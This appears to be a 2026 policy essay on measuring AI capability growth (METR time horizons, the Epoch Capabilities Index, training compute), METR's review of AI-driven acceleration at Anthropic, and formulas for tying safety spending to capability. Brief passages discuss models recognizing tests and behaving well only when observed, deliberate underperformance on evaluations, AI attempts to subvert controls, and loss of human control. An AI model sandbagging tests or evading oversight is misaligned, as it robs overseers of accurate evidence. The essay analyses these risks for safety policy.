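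Long tasks with checkable answers may also be unusual. A job that takes a person several weeks normally involves colleagues, changing goals and disagreement about whether the result is good. METR can extend its test to 100 or 200 hours by choosing work without these features, but the horizon would then represent a shrinking share of the work that takes people that long.

### Is the trend more reliable than the readings?

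Analysts have more reason to trust the doubling time than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the calculation while allowing for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if the timings are all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the human attempts that failed raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR may also have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, an untested bias that could change the doubling time as well as the horizons.

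These checks all use the same tasks, and a new set of tasks can change the trend. When METR (2026) expanded its test in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. This raised the implied increase over a year from tenfold to seventeenfold, though no model had changed. METR considered the new set an improvement but thought its tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The fitting method also affects the estimates. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, with less effect on older ones.

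Each doubling of an AI system's time horizon doesn't represent the same gain in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the performance of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. Tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A formula that adds two points for every doubling would have raised budgets sharply during a period when models improved relatively little.

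The estimate can also depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved almost 60 percent of the tasks lasting one to two hours but had an official horizon of 59 minutes. It solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. The post objects to drawing broad conclusions about AI progress from just 14 tasks. A lab could change its result by training on similar tasks.

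### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI calculates its index, the ECI, from scores on 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, without timing people. Few models have scores on all of them, and a score of 60 percent means more on a hard test than on an easy one. Epoch AI therefore uses *item response theory*, a method examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. It estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together.

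Epoch AI uses this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI). *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and the slope α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

The index can compare two models that have no test in common by using a third model that took both of their tests. Suppose an old test and a new test both have a slope of 0.1, and a model with an ECI of 140 scores 90 percent on the old one and 30 percent on the new one. The formula then gives a difficulty of 118 for the old test and about 148 for the new one. An earlier model that scored 50 percent on the old test alone has an ECI of 118, and a later model that scored 60 percent on the new test alone has an ECI of about 152. Epoch AI does this for all its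 models and benchmarks at once, using a statistical method that also gives a range of plausible values for each score.

Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025, and it places every other model relative to those two. The effect of one point on a model's score depends on the benchmark. Near the middle of a benchmark's range, one point adds about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and about 5 on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope. On a benchmark that a model has almost mastered, it adds practically nothing. The two reference models were released less than 14 months apart, so one point corresponded to about three weeks of progress at that pace.

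In data that run to December 2025, Epoch AI's index scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 (90 percent interval 151.5 to 158.4) and GPT-5.2 at 152.0 (149.0 to 157.0). Because the intervals overlap so much, the index couldn't show which model was stronger. The interval for Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was 13 points wide, or about nine months of progress.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's best-known finding from the index is that progress sped up. The top score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years of its data as over the previous two, and the best fit shows growth accelerating by 90 percent in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons also accelerated, by 40 percent in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that the speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with labs' heavier use of reinforcement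 learning.

The dates match only roughly, because OpenAI didn't release o1-preview, the first well-known reasoning model, until September 2024. A fitted turning point can easily be some months off. Two differently built measures both sped up within the same year, which is fairly strong evidence that progress accelerated but much weaker evidence about when or why.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that nobody has a scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of extra capability, as each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. Epoch AI's scale gets its spacing from the logistic formula. A different formula could rank the models in the same order but change the gaps between them, and any claim of acceleration depends on those gaps.

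This objection is weaker against thresholds than against formulas that require a lab to invest more in safety for each extra point. Such a formula needs evenly spaced points, but a threshold only separates models above a line from those below it, so the scores only need to rank models correctly.

High scores also overstate what the models can do at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tests six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own offices. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI records in its own work, at an 80 percent success rate, and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because the companies and METR define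 tasks and success differently. But METR has also found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of letting a program check it.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate the number:

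training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it processes. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Outsiders can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve, and the length of the training run. Ten thousand H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

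The leading labs rarely publish these inputs any more. A commenter on Epoch AI's post launching its index pointed out that compute data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Outsiders can still guess the figures from a lab's data centers and prices, but the guesses can be several times too high or too low.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities serious enough to pose systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties such as risk assessment. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP. Llama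 3.1 is well above the EU threshold but well below the American ones.

Lawmakers chose compute because a lab that has reserved the chips for a training run knows roughly how many operations the run will take, before there is a model to test. Compute is also easy to calculate from the lab's own records, and a high threshold exempts small companies.

The weakness of training compute as a measure is that labs keep getting more capability from the same amount. Google's PaLM, from April 2022, used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula above. Two years later, Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model with about 7 × 10²³. Epoch AI's index puts the Llama model at 116.6 and PaLM at 114.6, with almost completely overlapping intervals, so Meta got about the same capability with less than a third of the compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance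 halves about every eight months. If that continued, a lab could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model from January 2026 with 10²⁵ FLOP by the spring of 2028, a tenth of California's threshold. Anthropic's first scaling policy counted effective compute for this reason, but estimating the efficiency gain requires capability tests.

Later training stages have weakened the link further. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model when it came out in February 2025, and it scores 137 on the index. The much smaller o3-mini, released a month earlier and trained to reason with reinforcement learning, scores 141. California's law counts reinforcement learning and other later training toward the total. It doesn't count better tools or the compute a model uses when it answers, though a reasoning model can do better by working longer.

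A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time as chips get cheaper. A lab with an ordinary model could exceed the threshold while a more efficient lab with a more dangerous model stayed below it.

### Models that recognize a test

Models are getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, which affects METR's test and Epoch AI's index but not training compute. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both evaluations and real use. The best models told the two apart far better than chance, though not as well as people did.

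Tests of conduct suffer most when a model recognizes them, because it may behave well only while it appears to be observed. Recognition matters less for a test of ability, as long as the model still performs as well as it can. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, so any capable model can probably recognize them as tests, and models have kept scoring higher on them.

Labs like Cedar, the invented lab with modest aims and strong models, would gain from a low score under a capability rule. They could train a model to do poorly on anything that resembles METR's tasks without making it worse in ordinary use. Evaluators could check for this by briefly training the model on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps, or by comparing its results with its work for customers. Labs also have some incentive not to lower a public model's scores, because a model that did badly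 on 41 well-known benchmarks would be hard to sell, but this incentive doesn't apply to a model that only the lab's own staff use.

### Comparing the measures

| | Time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | One to two weeks of testing at least, often much longer until publication | Until enough benchmark scores exist | None for the lab, months for outsiders unless the law requires notice |
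| Unreleased models | Only with the lab's permission | Mostly absent | Covered if the lab must report |
| Cost | High, because people must do long tasks | Low, because it reuses existing tests | Very low |
| Uncertainty | Up to a factor of 2.3 from human timings alone | Several points either way | Small with the lab's records, severalfold without |
| Ease of gaming | A few long tasks can move the result | A lab must shift many scores | A model can't underperform, but a lab can undercount |

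The errors are easier to compare in months of progress. A factor of 2.3 in the time horizon is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the present pace. Gemini 3 Pro's whole interval on the index was just under seven points wide, or between four and five months. The two errors are therefore similar in size, at least when METR has enough hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is more than a year of progress.

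Limited access to unreleased models weakens both tests. METR publishes a time horizon only after a model is public, and it warns readers on its website not to treat the list as a complete record of the strongest models. It tests some models before release, on terms it agrees with the lab. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23 and published them on November 9, after Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the text. In those seven weeks, the leading time horizon would have grown by about a third. METR had wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

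### Choosing a measure for several years

Capability tests quickly lose their usefulness. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam from 2020, the best score rose from 44 percent to 86 percent in three years and then stalled around 90, partly because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. Little more than a year after introducing its original test, METR began to warn on its website about the longest readings.

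METR can't solve this by adding enough long tasks in advance. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow about 100,000-fold in five years, from 27 hours to nearly 3 million, or some 1,400 years of full-time work. The trend may well break before then, but a five-year commitment in human hours would need tasks that nobody could time. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* predicts that the time horizon in its original form will at some point not be worth maintaining. Possible replacements include data from real use and AI judges that estimate a task's difficulty, but many of these wouldn't produce the figure in human hours that a budget written in hours depends on.

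The unit for measuring training compute will still mean the same thing in 2031, but a given amount of compute will produce a more capable model as training becomes more efficient. Compute works best as a filter for deciding which labs have to submit their models for testing, and regulators would need to lower the compute threshold from time to time.

The index is the strongest candidate for the commitment itself, because Epoch AI designed it to outlast individual benchmarks. New tests can join the scale as long as some models take both the old and new ones. But the index can still run out of hard tests. Epoch AI scores a model only if at least four of its results fall between 10 and 90 percent, so a model that mastered nearly everything would get no score. A commitment would have to require new benchmarks well before that happened, and a period in which the same models took both the old and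 new sets.

A rule that ties safety spending to measured capability should also use thresholds, which still work if the spacing of the scale changes, and should define them by reference models instead of scores. "More capable than GPT-5" keeps its meaning if Epoch AI recalculates every score, as long as someone can still run GPT-5 on the new tests. The required spending should depend on the upper end of the uncertainty interval around a model's score. If the threshold were 160 and a model scored 158, with an interval from 154 to 163, the lab would owe the higher amount. Withholding results would usually widen the interval, so a lab would gain little by doing it.

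These measures don't cover a lab's internal models, so Cedar could still keep its best model for its own staff and score low. To prevent this, the commitment would have to require Cedar to run the same benchmarks on its internal models by a fixed date, with an outsider present to check how it runs them.

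## Measurements taken inside the labs

Labs usually use a new model internally before they release it, and they never release some models. The 27-hour time horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November comes from public models, so the strongest systems inside the labs can probably do longer tasks.

If the delay between internal use and public release is steady, public scores understate a lab's current capability but show the right rate of growth. For example, if a lab released every model three months after its staff began using it, and time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the internal time horizon would be about 1.8 times the public one. Public scores give the wrong rate when the delay grows or when a lab withholds its newest models altogether, because the latest part of the trend is then missing.

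Judging by Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump in otherwise steady progress, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Adding the recent internal models undermines that argument and raises the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 times its earlier pace to about 1.9 times. An analyst needs a date for an unreleased model to put it on the same timeline as released ones, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says the day it became available to most employees was one of the most useful facts METR obtained.

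The delay also matters more than an ordinary publishing delay because researchers use the unreleased model to build the next one. It may already have helped produce a stronger model by the time outsiders can test it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that calculates time horizons, has made the most detailed outside measurement of this effect so far. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview staff. The work ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined data on training compute, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased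 models. Anthropic also shared its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and its forecasts for a future model.

METR found the access better than it had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive direct access to the unreleased models. It worked from Anthropic's records, so any mistake in how Anthropic tested those models could affect METR's results.

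The main result is a ratio of two growth rates:

acceleration = growth rate since October 2025 / growth rate from March 2024 to October 2025

METR measured growth with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If Anthropic's score had risen by one point a month in the earlier period, an acceleration of 1.9 would mean it has risen by 1.9 points a month since then. At that rate, the score would rise by 22.8 points in a year, which would have taken nearly two years at the old pace.

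| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About twice, but 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising |

All of these estimates are above one, so the evidence that Anthropic sped up is much stronger than the evidence that it doubled its pace. METR also limits the finding to well-specified tasks and considers the link to broader abilities uncertain.

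METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The first is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. If the scores near October 2025 were too low, growth before that date would look too slow and growth afterward too fast. The second is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would be a reason to give less weight to the comparison with those developers' models. Which explanation is right matters to anyone setting a budget, because 1.4 is a modest speedup and 1.9 is almost a doubling.

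The ratio also depends on the index having evenly spaced points, which nobody can guarantee, and its benchmarks are running out of questions that are hard for Anthropic's models. METR adds that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. That seems unlikely for the industry as a whole, because the speedup reported in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates from April 2024, before nearly all of METR's comparison period. If Anthropic followed the industry's pattern, its present pace would be about 3.6 times (1.9 × 1.9) its pace in 2022 and 2023.

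Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research is a doubling of the rate of progress, and METR's interval runs from well below that to well above it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. That same week, Anthropic said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and shortly afterward it declared that it had. A rule based on the upper end of the interval, 2.8, would have triggered the higher safety requirement without waiting for Anthropic to decide whether it had met the threshold.

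### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. At that share, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when the speedup began in late 2025.

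AI still mostly assists researchers. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

Cotra explains why AI would have to multiply researchers' work by far more than two to double the pace of progress. Capability, measured as effective compute, is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of a lab's methods. Suppose that the ninefold growth in Anthropic's example of a normal year is threefold from chips and threefold from better methods. In a double-speed year, capability would grow 81-fold. If chips still contributed a factor of three, methods would have to contribute a factor of 27, which is three normal years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as normal.

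Better methods in turn require both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple economic model gives:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(researchers' labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, labor must rise ninefold for methods to improve three times as fast. Cotra gets a range of about four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster researchers use up the easiest ideas sooner. That would be like each researcher doing ten days of work every day.

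Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times from internal AI models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the estimate from a very simple model. But agreement between such a simple model and an informal self-report isn't strong evidence. METR (2026) distinguished the speed of work from its value when designing a survey on AI use. For example, someone who uses AI to finish five quick analyses that weren't worth doing before works much faster but produces only slightly more value.

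Researchers had also doubted earlier claims of this kind. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged a fourfold speedup across all staff work very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several economic models, and all of them implied that researchers' effective output had at least doubled. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with this conclusion, which holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI wrote most of it.

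Growth in the capability score is more useful for setting a safety budget than any of these labor estimates. It doesn't depend on what staff believe about their own productivity, and it measures what the budget is supposed to keep up with. The labor estimates are still worth collecting as a possible early warning, because a jump in researchers' output should come before the better models it produces.

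### How much research does Claude lead?

Using ratings by its own models, Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Wheatley explains that AI "leads" rather than "collaborates" with people when it makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take.

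A percentage like this depends on how a lab divides its work into tasks and samples them. Suppose a lab rates 100 tasks. AI led 26 that would each have taken a person one hour, and people led 74 that took ten hours each. AI led 26 percent of the tasks, but those tasks account for only about 3 percent of the hours. Two labs' percentages can be compared only if both labs use the same unit and sampling method.

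The share alone is also a poor measure of speed. If AI finished the 26 percent instantly and gave no help with the rest, the whole would still take 74 percent as long as before, which is only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). METR's higher estimate is compatible with this because AI also speeds up work that people lead.

The measure's main weakness is that Claude rates Claude's work. A model may overrate decisions that resemble its own, or misjudge how much an engineer contributed in conversations it never saw. If Anthropic replaced the rating model between February and August, some of the rise could come from that change. But a moderate bias can't explain the whole increase. If the August rating were twice as high as it should be, the true share would be 13 percent, still at least thirteen times the February figure. Anthropic could check the trend by having one fixed model rate both months'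 work and by asking people to rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings.

Mowshowitz quotes the commentator Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Any change in how generously the model rates its own work would shift those dates.

### Metrics for AI R&D automation

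In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed a wider set of measurements. They argue that no single metric tracks automation well, but that several together can offset one another's weaknesses. For example, if a lab let AI make more high-stakes decisions and also found more defects in AI-generated research, the combination would be more worrying than either change alone.

They are particularly concerned with the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by freeing researchers to check results, or by leaving detailed logs that human work doesn't produce. It could widen the gap if AI systems produce more experiments than people can review, or if researchers lose the hands-on knowledge they need to notice errors.

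| Proposed metric | What labs have made public |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Anthropic has reported results on benchmarks such as CORE-Bench |
| Staff surveys on productivity | Anthropic summarized one in its February risk report |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Partly covered by Anthropic's measure of AI-led work |
| How well oversight of AI works | Partly covered by Anthropic's oversight measure and OpenAI's figures on human intervention |
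| Attempts by AI to subvert controls | Accounts of individual incidents, such as OpenAI's in July |
| How the lab divides its compute | Anthropic published one week's figures |
| Spending on compute compared with spending on people | Partial figures in stock-market filings |
| Trials comparing people with and without AI, researchers' use of time, and lists of what AI systems may do | Absent from Anthropic's three measurements and OpenAI's usage figures |

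Chan and colleagues want companies to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research. They suggest that safety may be harder to accelerate because its progress is harder to measure, especially if an AI system hides its misbehavior. OpenAI has written that it can't assume progress in safety will keep pace with progress in capability. None of the figures in the table establishes whether safety is keeping pace. METR's assessment doesn't either, because the AECI measures only capability.

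This is a serious gap for a rule on safety investment. If AI doubled the speed of both capability and safety research, a constant safety share might be enough for safety to keep pace. If it doubled the speed of capability research but sped up safety research by only a fifth, safety would fall further behind each year with the same share of the chips. Chan and colleagues judge that surveys and research tests that separate the two kinds of work are among the easiest metrics on the list for a company to adopt.

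### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Cotra, METR's reasons for attributing most of the speedup to AI are also missing.

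The public can therefore see the AECI analysis but can't check most of what persuaded METR. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the argument. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it.

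Anthropic said it redacted confidential details because they could help other developers move faster. Safety advocates should share this concern, because competitors could learn what to copy from a detailed account of which methods had improved Anthropic's models, and faster competitors would leave everyone less time for safety work. But a company can give the same reason for withholding almost any sign of rapid progress, and in this case Anthropic decided for itself what qualified. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it commercial reasons to control what appeared, though nothing published shows that they influenced the redactions.

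In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence was accurate, but readers would hardly have guessed from it that the company thought it might already have passed its own threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That wording would have revealed nothing about Anthropic's methods.

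The best argument for disclosure is that labs can publish results without revealing their techniques. Competitors can learn from a growth rate, a confidence interval or a share of AI-led work that a lab is moving quickly, but they learn very little about how to catch up. Anthropic has said that labs should "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows". In December, a month after METR's assessment, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve in response to OpenAI's release of its own. Kaplan acknowledges that labs rarely share such data, but both companies evidently decided that they could.

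Some evidence would help competitors if published, but officials could see it in confidence. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get the assessment at all, but supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

### Access and independence

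An outside evaluator can criticize a lab freely but sees little of its evidence. METR's May review of Anthropic's February risk report is a partial example. The report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, and METR had received only some of it through other work with Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* doesn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out. METR criticized the report's reasoning but couldn't measure Anthropic's pace itself until the company gave it access.

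Once inside Anthropic, METR depended on the company in several ways. It took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. It kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it published an unwelcome finding about how much Anthropic had removed. The arrangement still relies on the integrity of a small group that needs the lab's consent for its next assignment.

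For now, the access seems worth its drawbacks. No outsider could have calculated the 1.9 figure from public models, and METR's disclosures let readers see where they have to trust it. Having more than one evaluator would reduce this reliance on METR, since a lab would find it harder to drop a team that criticized it if others had seen the same data. Anthropic plans to admit outside evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk staff.

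Measurements inside the labs could start with a check that METR planned but didn't get to finish, on how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped that part of METR's assessment midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, so the assessment doesn't independently confirm the 6 percent safety share that Anthropic published in September.

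## How much to spend on safety, and when

To turn a capability measurement into a safety budget, someone has to choose a formula. The four kinds compared below use the time horizon *h* in hours, its doubling time *d* in months, and the lead time *L* of safety work in months. The percentages are invented for illustration.

| Formula | Safety share |
|---|---|
| Constant | 10% |
| Level | 5% + 2% × log₂ *h* |
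| Rate of change | 3% × (12 / *d*) |
| Projected level | 5% + 2% × log₂(*h* × 2^(*L*/*d*)) |

The level formula is the slope used earlier. The rate formula requires three points for each doubling per year. The projected-level formula applies the same slope to the time horizon that the lab's models should reach one lead time from now. With a lead time of 12 months, four hypothetical labs would owe these shares:

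| Lab's best model | Constant | Level | Rate of change | Projected level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | 10% | 13% | 10% | 19.7% |
| 16 hours, doubling every 7 months | 10% | 13% | 5.1% | 16.4% |
| 16 hours, no longer improving | 10% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| 1 hour, doubling every 3.6 months | 10% | 5% | 10% | 11.7% |

A constant share is the easiest to check, because nobody has to measure capability. But a lab owes the same 10 percent whether it has a one-hour model or a 16-hour one. The level formula corrects this, but the money arrives only when the dangerous model does, and the research it pays for arrives even later.

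The rate formula reflects a sensible idea, that a lab that improves its models quickly has less time to study each one. But it is a bad rule on its own because it requires no safety spending from the lab that has stopped improving, even though that lab's 16-hour model is as dangerous as it was the month before.

With this slope, the projected-level formula works out to the level formula plus a charge for speed:

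projected share = present share + 2% × *L* / *d*

At the faster pace, a lab that could finish its safety work in a month would need to add about half a percentage point, and one that needed a year would need to add 6.7 points. In principle, this is the best of the four because the weight on speed depends on how long the work takes, but it is the only one that needs a forecast.

Any formula that rises with capability needs a ceiling. At the present pace, the level formula raises the required safety share by 6.7 percentage points a year. A lab with a 27-hour model would have to devote 14.5 percent of its compute to safety today and a third in less than three years. If the 16-hour lab in the top row also quadrupled its compute each year, its safety budget would grow about sixfold in the first year. Few research teams can use six times as many chips a year later, so the formula should probably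 limit yearly growth or let the lab save part of the budget for later.

### How far models move during a safety project

At the doubling time of about 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, a 12-month safety project that begins when models reach a threshold ends when time horizons are about ten times longer:

2^(12/3.6) = 2^3.33 ≈ 10

If horizons doubled every seven months, as they did on the older trend, they would be only 3.3 times longer by the end.

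| Length of project | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 102 times | 11 times |

Suppose a lab starts building a new monitoring system when its models can do eight-hour tasks, and the work takes a year. On the faster trend, models can do tasks of about 80 hours, or two working weeks, by the time the system is ready. On the slower trend, they can do tasks of about 26 hours, or just over three working days. A monitoring system designed for eight-hour tasks might still work for 26-hour tasks, but it is much less likely to work for 80-hour ones.

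To have the system ready by the time models reach eight hours, the lab would have to start when they were at about 48 minutes on the faster trend, or 2.4 hours on the slower one. A three-month project could start when models were at 4.5 hours, even on the faster trend. Shortening the work can therefore be as valuable as funding it earlier.

For any project shorter than about three years, the possible 2.3-fold error in the present horizon matters more than a 10 percent error in the doubling time, which is larger than the change in any variation that ErnestScribbler tried. If the doubling time were 10 percent shorter or longer than 3.6 months, horizons would grow about 13-fold or eightfold in a year instead of tenfold.

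A change in the trend itself would be more serious. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), a response to METR's assessment of Anthropic, describes a loop in which better models supply more research labor, which produces more progress and so better models. Davidson now strongly expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could still keep the loop from accelerating. If the doubling time fell steadily from 3.6 months to 2.4 during a year-long project, horizons would grow about 17-fold.

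The forecast could also be too high for some dangers. Newsroom America notes that it is still unclear how far progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to other work. A program can check whether a hacking attempt succeeded, so the trend is a reasonable guide for a project on hacking safeguards, but it is a weaker guide for one on AI systems that choose a lab's research direction.

### Correcting the forecast with a lab's plans

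Stated goals can improve a capability rule because a trend reflects only past results, while a lab knows about changes that haven't yet affected its models. For example, it may be about to open a data center, suspend a training run or move staff from products to research.

Suppose a lab announces new chips that should double its pace of improvement six months from now. Its horizon would double every 3.6 months until then and every 1.8 months afterward. It would double five times in a year, growing 32-fold, compared with tenfold on the old trend. If the lab instead stopped improving its models for two months, growth over the year would be about sevenfold.

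Compute contracts deserve more weight than announcements. According to Gan, Anthropic has reported that it gets most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before it uses the chips. Such commitments are expensive to fake and give some indication of a lab's capacity a year or more ahead. But Anthropic also describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", so the contracts don't show how much of it will go to research.

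When a lab sets a date for its goal, safety researchers have a deadline. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If outsiders needed two years to develop ways of checking such a system's work, they should have started by March 2026, and a one-year project has to start by March 2027. This calculation doesn't require a capability trend, but it depends entirely on the date being roughly right.

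A regulator should raise the projection as soon as a lab announces a plan that warrants it, but lower the projection only after the lab has carried out its plan. Otherwise a lab could announce a pause, receive a smaller safety requirement and keep training. Like a rule based on stated goals, this rule would discourage labs from publishing ambitious plans, which is another reason to rely on contracts and securities filings that labs have to produce anyway.

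### Gan's model of a lab

The percentages in these formulas are invented, not based on any estimate of how much safety research reduces risk. Gan's economic model of a lab at least makes the necessary assumptions explicit. It covers a *takeoff period*, which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The catastrophe it considers is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

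At every moment, the lab divides its compute among capability research (*x*), safety research (*s*) and service to customers (*i*):

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1

The reference split of compute is 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. Any extra compute for safety must come from capability research or customers.

Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. In the baseline, it rises at this rate:

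d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × √(*x* × *K*)

*K* is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months. Because of the square root, a lab needs four times the research compute to double its pace. The term φ(*F*) is the help AI gives to capability research, and Gan assumes it grows tenfold over the period. At the reference split, the takeoff lasts 18 months. Halving the research share lengthens it by only about four months, partly because total compute keeps growing.

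Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*:

d*S*/d*t* = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%))

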